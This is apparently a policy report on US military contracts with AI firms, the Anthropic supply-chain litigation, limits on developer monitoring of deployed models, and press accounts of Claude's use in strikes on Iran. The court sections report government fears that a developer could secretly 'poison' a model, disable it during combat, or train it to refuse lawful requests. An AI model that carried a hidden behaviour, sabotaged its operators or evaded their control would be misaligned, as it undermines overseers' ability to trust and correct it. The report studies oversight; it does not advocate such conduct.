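Much less is known about the other companies' classified terms. The evidence on Google comes from a source who told Reuters in late April that the company had signed a deal for classified work, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan, which Hegseth announced at SpaceX, to put xAI's Grok model on classified and unclassified networks. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, was later among the companies in the May agreements. Unlike OpenAI, neither Google nor xAI has published extracts of its terms.

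When it announced the May agreements, the department said the tools would help combine data, understand situations and make decisions in "complex operational environments". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that OpenAI and SpaceX had already supplied tools for military scenarios, and that the new agreements extended their use to everyday operations. The announcement's phrase "lawful operational use" closely matches the wording the January memorandum required, so the May contracts probably contain that wording, though their texts remain secret.

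OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. If other companies accepted, their contracts may also provide for safeguards that the developer runs. These would make little sense for some companies, such as Reflection, a start-up that set out to build models with downloadable weights. If the department runs such a model on its own computers, Reflection can train the model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, but can't monitor it afterwards or stop the department from retraining it.

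In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the commentator Zvi (2026) wrote that he was confident Claude Gov had outside classifiers that could refuse requests, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. He acknowledged that he had no direct access to the contract's language. The California court's account differs on both points and should carry more weight because both sides in the lawsuit accepted it. OpenAI's claim that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's is hard to assess because neither contract is public in full.

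The number of suppliers matters as much as the terms of any one contract. According to the Miami Herald, defence officials hoped that the May deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use". But intelligence analysts still depended on Anthropic's models at the time, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems. Once those problems are solved, the Pentagon can use another company's model for a task that one company's terms forbid. A foreign overseer who obtained OpenAI's complete contract would still not know what the Pentagon as a whole is allowed to do.

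## What court records say about control after delivery

A developer can write limits into a contract but have no way to check whether the customer follows them. The Department of Defense justified calling Anthropic a supply chain risk partly by claiming that the company could switch off Claude during a war. To rebut this in court, Anthropic's officers described under oath how Claude Gov reaches military networks and who controls it there.

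Hegseth signed two letters on 3 March 2026, each relying on a different statute, which led to two court cases, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. Section 3252 is a narrow law about the Pentagon's own supply chain. Anthropic challenged the letter based on it before Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in northern California, along with orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media. Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing generally, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Neither court was reviewing the other's decision. The government also appealed an injunction that Lin issued in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

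### Claude Gov as the courts describe it

American agencies were using Claude through Palantir before Claude Gov existed. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Department of War began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). An overseer who asked only about Claude Gov could therefore miss several months of military use. Contractors also sell the government products that contain Claude or that they built with its help, and some of these may not involve Claude Gov.

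Claude Gov also has customers outside the military. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, announced an agreement to offer it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. The usage rules in the court record applied to the Pentagon's work, so they don't settle whether a civilian law enforcement agency could use the model, for example, to sort protest organisers by how easy they would be to prosecute.

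Claude Gov has a looser usage policy than the commercial Claude and a monitor that can't intervene. Unlike the commercial Claude, it can also analyse documents marked "Top Secret", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's only role in putting its models on the Pentagon's systems is to provide them to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Staff use Claude Gov through the platforms of partner companies, which agreed to the Pentagon's version of the usage policy. If an officer had violated one of Anthropic's limits on use, the company's most direct complaint might therefore have been against a contractor that needs the Pentagon's business.

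Before a new Claude model goes into service, the department and the cloud companies that host it check its security and evaluate its behaviour. Testers give the model prompts that imitate its intended uses and compare its answers with people's answers and with reference results from models. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the department's feedback, so the department's testers probably know better than Anthropic how often Claude Gov refuses military requests.

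A model in service doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department tests and approves before it replaces the old one.

### What Anthropic cannot see or stop

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, stated that once a model is in service on the department's systems, Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or view the prompts. Lin concluded that the usage policy is only a contractual limit, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The company told the D.C. Circuit the same in April, according to MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

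The government first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. In the 2 March memorandum behind the designation, Michael wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which Anthropic might disable during combat. In a declaration on 17 March he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model in service, and Lin treated this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded. The government abandoned the claim in the D.C. Circuit too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's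 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

This concession is the strongest evidence about control in either case. Anthropic had an interest in looking powerless because it was defending itself against a charge of potential sabotage, but the department had the opposite interest and could inspect its own networks. The department had ordered an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and never told the court that the audit had found any.

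The evidence is still limited, because no neutral expert examined Claude Gov for either judge, and a fact is "undisputed" in an American court when the other side offers no real evidence against it. A government may also leave a statement unchallenged because contradicting it would mean describing a classified system in public. Lin used Ramasamy's declaration mainly as background in her review of the designation, and noted that she would have reached the same conclusion without it. But the government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the department's testing.

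Secrecy is a smaller problem here than in most national security cases, at least in California, where the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. The record consists of emails, letters, memoranda and other papers behind the decision to exclude Anthropic. It doesn't cover how anyone used Claude, so it can't show whether the department kept within Anthropic's limits.

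One episode suggests that a developer without access to prompts can still learn about particular uses from business partners, customers' feedback or the news. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the department's operations. The court papers don't show how the executive knew about the use, or whether the question concerned law, ethics or reliability. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

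Anthropic might also have learned how its models were used through calls from the department. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its two limits. Michael presented this as a demand for a role in operational decisions, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. Anthropic would have learned about some of the most sensitive uses from such calls, but only when officials chose to make them, and an official who meant to ignore the limit wouldn't have called.

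### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it, or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. She reasoned that if insisting on contract terms were enough, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found difficult.

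In their last technical argument, the department's lawyers feared that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version of its model before delivery so that it followed Anthropic's moral judgments instead of the department's instructions. Lin answered that the department tests every model beforehand and decides when to install it, and that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a planted flaw. That lack of evidence doesn't establish that testers could find every hidden behaviour in a large model. Lin added that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

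Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The timing persuaded her that the security rationale was a pretext. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formalised the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department had also broken its own rules, which required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

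The ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. They did not yet address which side was right.

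On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the first items on this list show the law requires a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. They held that a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning harm, and that Anthropic had done so by training restrictions into Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

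Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the main steps of the court's reasoning. Katsas wrote that Anthropic, by its own account, "encodes restrictions into Claude" to stop the model doing certain tasks. The department could therefore reasonably fear that the company would block functions the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the two cases involved different statutes.

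According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send updates, so it didn't need to find that the company controls the model after delivery. This seems at odds with the evidence in California that Anthropic can't update a model in service and that the department must approve each replacement. Katsas suggested an answer at the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the one the department would need in three months, because AI changes so fast. The department can always reject a new model, but if it needs one every few months, rejecting them would leave it with outdated technology.

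Lin drew a different conclusion from the same dependence. Because the department decides when to install a new model, she saw no emergency that excused acting without notice. The D.C. Circuit majority thought earlier notice wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. The two courts are fairly close on the facts about control, since neither relied on the idea that Anthropic can access a model already in use. The majority's reasoning concerns what a developer can do before delivery.

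The majority also counted past refusals against the company, even though Anthropic had since resolved them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that during the hearing, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". This concern would apply to any large language model, as Lin pointed out in her own case.

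Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that her dissent concerned the definition of a supply chain risk. According to its summary, she argued that Anthropic met the definition, but given her remarks and her vote, this is almost certainly an error for "did not meet".

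Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. The company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that Hegseth bypassed the law's safeguards on notice. It also argues that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA's description of the petition in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, and that the government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. The full court had not yet decided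 whether to hear the case.

For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

If the decision stands, other developers that train refusals into their models against the department's wishes will also give it a legal reason to exclude them. Trained refusals are among the few safeguards that stay with a model when it moves to a network the developer can't enter. A restriction that the department has agreed to in a contract would probably carry less risk of exclusion, since Katsas wrote about functions that the department considers authorised. A foreign overseer should therefore be cautious about assuming that a government version keeps the public model's refusals.

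### What each arrangement lets a developer report

OpenAI, by contrast, says it can verify that its limits are followed because it runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud, behind its own filters. It has said this only in public statements, which are weaker evidence than the sworn declarations Anthropic's officers gave about Claude Gov, which the department could contest.

The only direct comment on OpenAI's safeguards in Lin's ruling comes from Amodei, a rival. In an internal memorandum of 27 February, which the news site The Information published, he described the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He wrote it within hours of losing the government's business, and the government offered it as evidence of Anthropic's hostility. Lin had no reason to decide whether he was right about OpenAI.

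The table compares what each company could tell a foreign overseer if secrecy laws allowed it to answer. The OpenAI column depends on the company's public description being accurate.

| The overseer's question | Anthropic, for Claude Gov | OpenAI, for its classified cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Which model did you supply, and how did you train it? | Can answer | Can answer |
| Which uses does your contract forbid? | Can answer | Can answer; has published extracts |
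| Which requests does the model refuse? | Knows its own tests before delivery and whatever the department passes on | Knows its own tests, and probably how its filters are set |
| Did anyone use it to attack a German telephone company? | Can't tell from the model; might hear indirectly | Might be able to tell, if its staff can see the relevant records |
| Could you stop such a use? | Not on a model already delivered; could withhold the next one | Perhaps, by filtering requests or ending the service |

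Suppose that both companies told Berlin they knew of no American operation against the telephone network. Anthropic's statement would be very weak evidence, even if honest, because the company would probably say the same whether or not the operation had happened. OpenAI's statement would be stronger evidence if its monitoring works as described, because the company would at least have had a chance to detect the misuse.

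How much more depends on whether OpenAI's staff can read prompts on a classified network, which the released terms don't make clear. A filter for prohibited surveillance of Americans wouldn't be designed to flag a prompt about a German company. If a cleared engineer noticed the operation, the law would probably forbid telling the German government. OpenAI might then have to say it couldn't comment, as it would if nothing had happened.

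The arrangement that gives a developer more knowledge doesn't necessarily give a foreign overseer more information. It does mean there are people an investigator could later question and records they could examine, if the host government agreed or a court or legislature ordered it. With Claude Gov, those people and records are mostly at the department and its contractors.

The two rulings also make a legal risk in OpenAI's arrangement easier to see. In his memorandum, Michael objected to a supplier that could disable its technology or change how it behaved during an operation. That description fits a company running its own filters in the cloud better than it fits Anthropic, which has no access to a model after delivery. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology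 is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The institute, a think tank that supports the government in the case, was writing about Anthropic, but the argument applies at least as well to OpenAI.

The department might answer that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", so its filters enforce only terms both sides agreed to. This differs from Anthropic's position in February. But if OpenAI blocked a request that the department's lawyers considered lawful, it would be doing something close to what the D.C. Circuit majority called manipulation. OpenAI would be better placed than any other developer to detect a breach of its limits, but it would have a strong commercial reason not to act on it alone.

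For Claude Gov, an overseer would do better to question the model's operator than Anthropic. The department, its cloud providers or its platform contractors can presumably read the risk scores that Anthropic can't. A foreign overseer would need the American government's consent to see them.

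## What the US government tests and reports about its own use

If the government and its contractors hold most of the records, an overseer would want to know what US agencies learn about their own use of frontier models and how much of that they publish. Several government offices test these models, but none seems to have published results for a government version.

### CAISI's tests and who controls them

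CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

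Testers may need a classified environment because their questions are secret, even if they are testing the model that the public will get. CAISI describes its job as testing commercial AI systems, and its announcement doesn't mention versions made for agencies. Like UK AISI's findings, CAISI's would apply to a classified copy only if its weights are nearly the same as the tested model's.

Outsiders now see fewer of those findings. In June, White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement and to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI went on testing internally.

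In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI had published a chemistry benchmark with the centre, now abbreviated CAISSI. A company's benchmark doesn't show whether the centre can again publish its own assessments of particular models.

The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June gives security agencies the main decisions about dangerous cyber abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), these agencies are to build a secret benchmark, and the director of the NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them. Sharing a model is voluntary, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. If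 trusted partners get a model before everyone else, the government could have access more than 30 days before the public.

Mingyan Liu, who wrote the federation's analysis, objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes. She wants federally funded research centres, such as one run by MITRE, to check the assessments. This would probably make the results more reliable but wouldn't help a foreign overseer much, because those centres work for the same agencies and keep the same secrets. The NSA also isn't a neutral judge of cyber ability, since it breaks into foreign networks and could benefit from a model that is good at this.

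### Whether agencies have better models than the public

The NSA's reported use of Mythos in April is the best-known case of an agency using a model that the public couldn't buy. It isn't publicly known which checkpoint the NSA received or what its staff did with it.

Most defence staff probably had less capable AI than the public. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump told agencies to buy the newest models faster to close the "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce. In September an official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression of the unclassified platform, but it is consistent with the gap the memorandum describes.

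An overseer therefore shouldn't use a single estimate of the government's lead. For a break-in at a German telephone company, the relevant model is the best one available to a small team of specialists, which could be months ahead of anything on sale. The ordinary staff tools matter more for a large office that sorts travel records.

### How the Pentagon tests what it buys

The California court papers show that the department tests each new Claude model before putting it into service, but the scores aren't public. In September, Michael, the under secretary, gave reporters a less formal comparison, saying that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok far faster than both. Users' preferences are a reasonable way to choose a drafting tool but a poor way to find errors, because a confident wrong answer can please its reader. The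 department may also have run measured comparisons that Michael didn't mention.

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether the Pentagon's new weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its civilian posts cut from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number of civilian posts had risen to 45 by September 2025. The article summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress.

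The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for new weapons. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify any cases of this.

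These cuts matter for weapons that contain AI, but perhaps less for a language model that an agency buys as a cloud service. Congress designed operational testing around weapons programmes, whose products change slowly and have a defined purpose. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, and Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their release.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO report of 14 October on the department's AI projects. GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six officials had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project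 continuously after deployment. The survey can't support an estimate for the whole department, which has more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the survey doesn't show how many used frontier models.

The finding about monitoring still matters because, if the people building a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it in use, the department may have no record of some misuse, even for its own investigators. The principles come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding rules. The division that trains staff in them had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to clarify who is responsible for what and address the understaffing, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October.

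The department has set firmer rules for software development. Since 8 September, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The AI services they use for proprietary software must allow audits and monitoring by designated authorities. The rules don't cover intelligence analysis or targeting, but they show that the department considers such records practical.

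### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the department's main public requirements for testing weapons that act on their own. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request input from an operator. Testers must recheck it after significant changes. Senior officials must also approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

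Weapons that strike only targets chosen by an operator count as semi-autonomous and don't need the senior review, even if software found, ranked and proposed the targets. A language model that drafts a target list for an officer would therefore probably not need that review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) favours a smaller update. The difference matters most when an officer approves a list at a few seconds per target, because under the present definitions that approval can keep the software out of the senior review.

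The directive is public, but outsiders can't tell whether a given weapon passed the review, failed it or received a waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No updated text seems to be public. An update could change what OpenAI's contract allows, because the contract's weapons clause depends partly on department policy.

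The department has already revised a related document without announcing it. In April it approved new doctrine on how the military chooses targets, which foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine describes a possible future and isn't evidence that such systems are in use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The document isn't classified, but the newest edition available to the public dates from 2018, which shows that even unclassified rules on military AI can be unavailable to overseers.

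### What public inventories leave out

Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. Reported federal use more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The inventories follow Office of Management and Budget rules for systems outside national security. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to list their uses individually. For example, the health agency's use of Claude belongs in an inventory, but the NSA's use of Mythos doesn't.

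This makes it harder to detect the use of AI against domestic opponents. If a civilian law enforcement agency used a model to rank protest organisers, the project might belong in its inventory. But the agency could lawfully leave the project out if it ran the model on a system it classed as a national security system. An inventory with no such entry is therefore weak evidence that no such project exists.

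A framework issued in October 2024 with NSM-25, President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, partly filled this gap. It barred some uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required agencies to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses, though not a public one. In June Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework.

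Under Trump's memorandum, security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The state has publicly accepted this limit, so breaking it would be misuse. But the limit doesn't stop an agency from analysing personal data that it bought lawfully, and nobody can enforce the memorandum in court. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving only lip service to civil liberties. Trump also ordered new reporting rules for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by 3 September. The reports might restore some of the information in the old inventory, but probably only for readers inside the government.

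Two other parts of the memorandum affect what outsiders can learn. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing or sharing threat intelligence. They report these waivers to two White House advisers, and the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade a military AI system or prevent its use. OpenAI's filters could conflict with this rule unless the government has approved them, which gives the company another reason to be cautious about blocking requests.

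### GenAI.mil's user figures

The Pentagon's most detailed public figures on its own AI use come from GenAI.mil. The department counted 1.3 million users, "tens of millions of prompts" and hundreds of thousands of agents in the platform's first five months. Michael later put the number of users at 1.5 million in June, up from 80,000 in December, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*.

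These figures suggest light use by most people. Tens of millions of prompts from 1.3 million users is an average of about 15 to 75 each over five months, or at most one every two days. The total for agents is harder to interpret because an official told Vincent in September that it wasn't possible to build agents on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon may count simple saved instructions as agents, or the official may have lacked a feature that others had.

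The number of prompts doesn't show whether any of them were misuse. If an office sent 100 prompts a day about protest organisers for the whole five months, they would add up to about 15,000, or 0.03% of a total of 50 million, and the published figures would look the same without them. An investigator would need to know who sent which prompts and what happened to the answers.

The platform is also unclassified, so the most serious uses are unlikely to happen there. The department added ChatGPT and Grok, the platform's newest models, in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It advertised ChatGPT there for document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. It has published no comparable figures for the classified networks.

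### What Senator Warren could not learn

On 6 July Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sent Hegseth ten questions about the May agreements and asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified where possible. Warren (2026) wrote that, after an earlier letter in March, the only detail the department had given of the contracts was that they allowed lawful operational use. No reply to the July letter seems to be public. The table compares her questions with what other sources have disclosed.

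| What Warren asked | What is public |
|---|---|
| The full terms of all eight agreements, and whether they differ | Extracts from OpenAI's terms, and partly blacked-out papers on earlier contracts |
| How the department chose the companies, and why it chose Reflection, which had not released a model | A general aim of having several suppliers |
| Which other companies failed to reach an agreement | Only the dispute with Anthropic |
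| Whether talks with more suppliers are under way or planned | Nothing firm |
| What safeguards cover mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI's extracts |
| Whether Directive 3000.09 will change, whether AI helps to select targets, and who checks its accuracy | Trump's order to update the directive, and general assurances about human control |
| Whether the department uses AI on bulk data about Americans, or to choose Americans for surveillance | Nothing beyond the contract wording |
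| Whether the agreements allow incidental surveillance | OpenAI's clause bars only "intentional" surveillance |
| How the department picks a model for a task | Michael's remarks on users' preferences |
| How it compares the accuracy of different models | That it tests models before use, but no results |

The questions about surveillance and targeting are the most relevant to misuse, and almost no public information answers them. Congress as a whole may know more than Warren's list suggests, because members of the armed services and intelligence committees can receive classified briefings. A single senator's letter has no legal force. A committee could issue a subpoena, but Warren's party was in the minority.

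A foreign overseer has weaker tools than Warren, who could at least cite American law and the department's duty to inform Congress. She did not ask about operations against networks in allied countries, so even full answers might not have helped Germany.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that other lawmakers had also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach while it worked out safety measures with companies in secret. The Pentagon had also missed Congress's deadline for a report on how the cuts to its testing office had affected its work, and the report was still outstanding in May. A model may write the first draft of that report. Michael has said that AI cut the time needed for one such report from 200 hours to five.

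The Pentagon's inspector general could learn much more than Warren, because the office can examine classified records and take complaints from staff. But the secretary of defence can stop its audits and investigations to protect national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress, so some legislators could find out about an outright block. Findings on classified use would probably stay secret, and a foreign government might never hear of them.

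The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI to report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act also has a provision on waivers of the autonomous weapons policy. A separate Senate bill, S. 4697, refers to the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". That date is before Trump returned to office, so the sponsors probably wanted a standard that the present department couldn't rewrite.

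## Press and company reports of use in military operations

Senator Warren got no public answer about whether AI helps the Pentagon select targets, but newspapers had already reported part of the answer. Almost everything outsiders know about particular military uses of frontier models comes from journalists and their sources. Officials and companies have sometimes confirmed parts of these reports later.

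### Claude in the capture of Maduro

American special forces captured Maduro in January 2026. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and the Department of Defense, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately respond to its questions. Anthropic said it could not comment on whether any AI model was used in any specific operation, according to Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'* (2026).

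It is unclear what Claude did. Defense One (2026) refers to reports that Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools, while Reuters' summary of the Journal mentions only use in the operation. Either description could cover tasks as different as working out where Maduro slept and editing briefing slides.

Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) repeats a claim that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir after the raid how the military had used Claude. In the California court papers, Michael later complained about a comment to a software vendor on the use of Claude in an active operation. He was very probably referring to the same exchange. If so, a named official has confirmed that the military used Claude in a live operation, but not what it was used for.

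A test of the public Claude might have shown that the model summarises intelligence reports well, but not that the planners had used it.

### Claude and Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February, hours after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. By 3 March, Fortune (2026) was discussing a Wall Street Journal report on the use of Claude in the attack. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal as reporting that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

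The Washington Post then reported that the military had used the Maven platform, with Claude built in, to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said the platform helped the military analyse intelligence and rank targets in real time, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*. Bloomberg's sources also described Claude as central to Maven, Responsible Statecraft reports.

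On 12 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that in Iran Maven had combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he also said Maven identified which American unit was best placed to strike a target and drafted options for the attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. He was describing the whole platform, so his account doesn't establish which of these steps involved Claude. In September, Michael told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved off Claude, which confirms that some of it had used Claude.

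Claude almost certainly ran on Maven during the war, and Stanley's speech is good evidence that Maven helped to plan strikes. The claim that Claude itself identified targets depends on anonymous sources, and "target identification" could mean anything from proposing new targets based on raw intelligence to pulling the names and coordinates of known sites out of long documents. Defense One cautions that Claude is one part of a larger system and that reports that treat it as the whole misdescribe its role at Central Command.

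The figure of 1,000 targets is also easy to misuse, because the rate of strikes on the first day doesn't show how long an officer spent on each target. The rate works out at one target every 86 seconds, and Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, has argued that AI now recommends targets faster, in some ways, than people can think. But planners can prepare target lists months before a war, so an investigator would need the approval times.

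Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) reports that NATO's communications agency acquired a version of Maven in March 2025, so European officials may know more about it than about most American military software. Allied officers can learn what the platform does from their own copy, but not which model the Americans had connected or what Central Command asked it.

Tests of public models gave some reason to worry about this use, because the models in one simulation had chosen civilian objects as targets. But the tests couldn't reveal that Central Command had connected Claude to Maven.

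### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Defense One reports that 175 people died, while Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* reports at least 150 deaths and notes that the UN had not confirmed a number.

Less than two weeks later, the New York Times, citing officials, reported the American investigation's preliminary finding that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied old intelligence in which the building was still part of a neighbouring military base. According to Forecast International, the newspaper's own analysis of geographic data showed that the school was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, so some of the targeting data was about a decade out of date.

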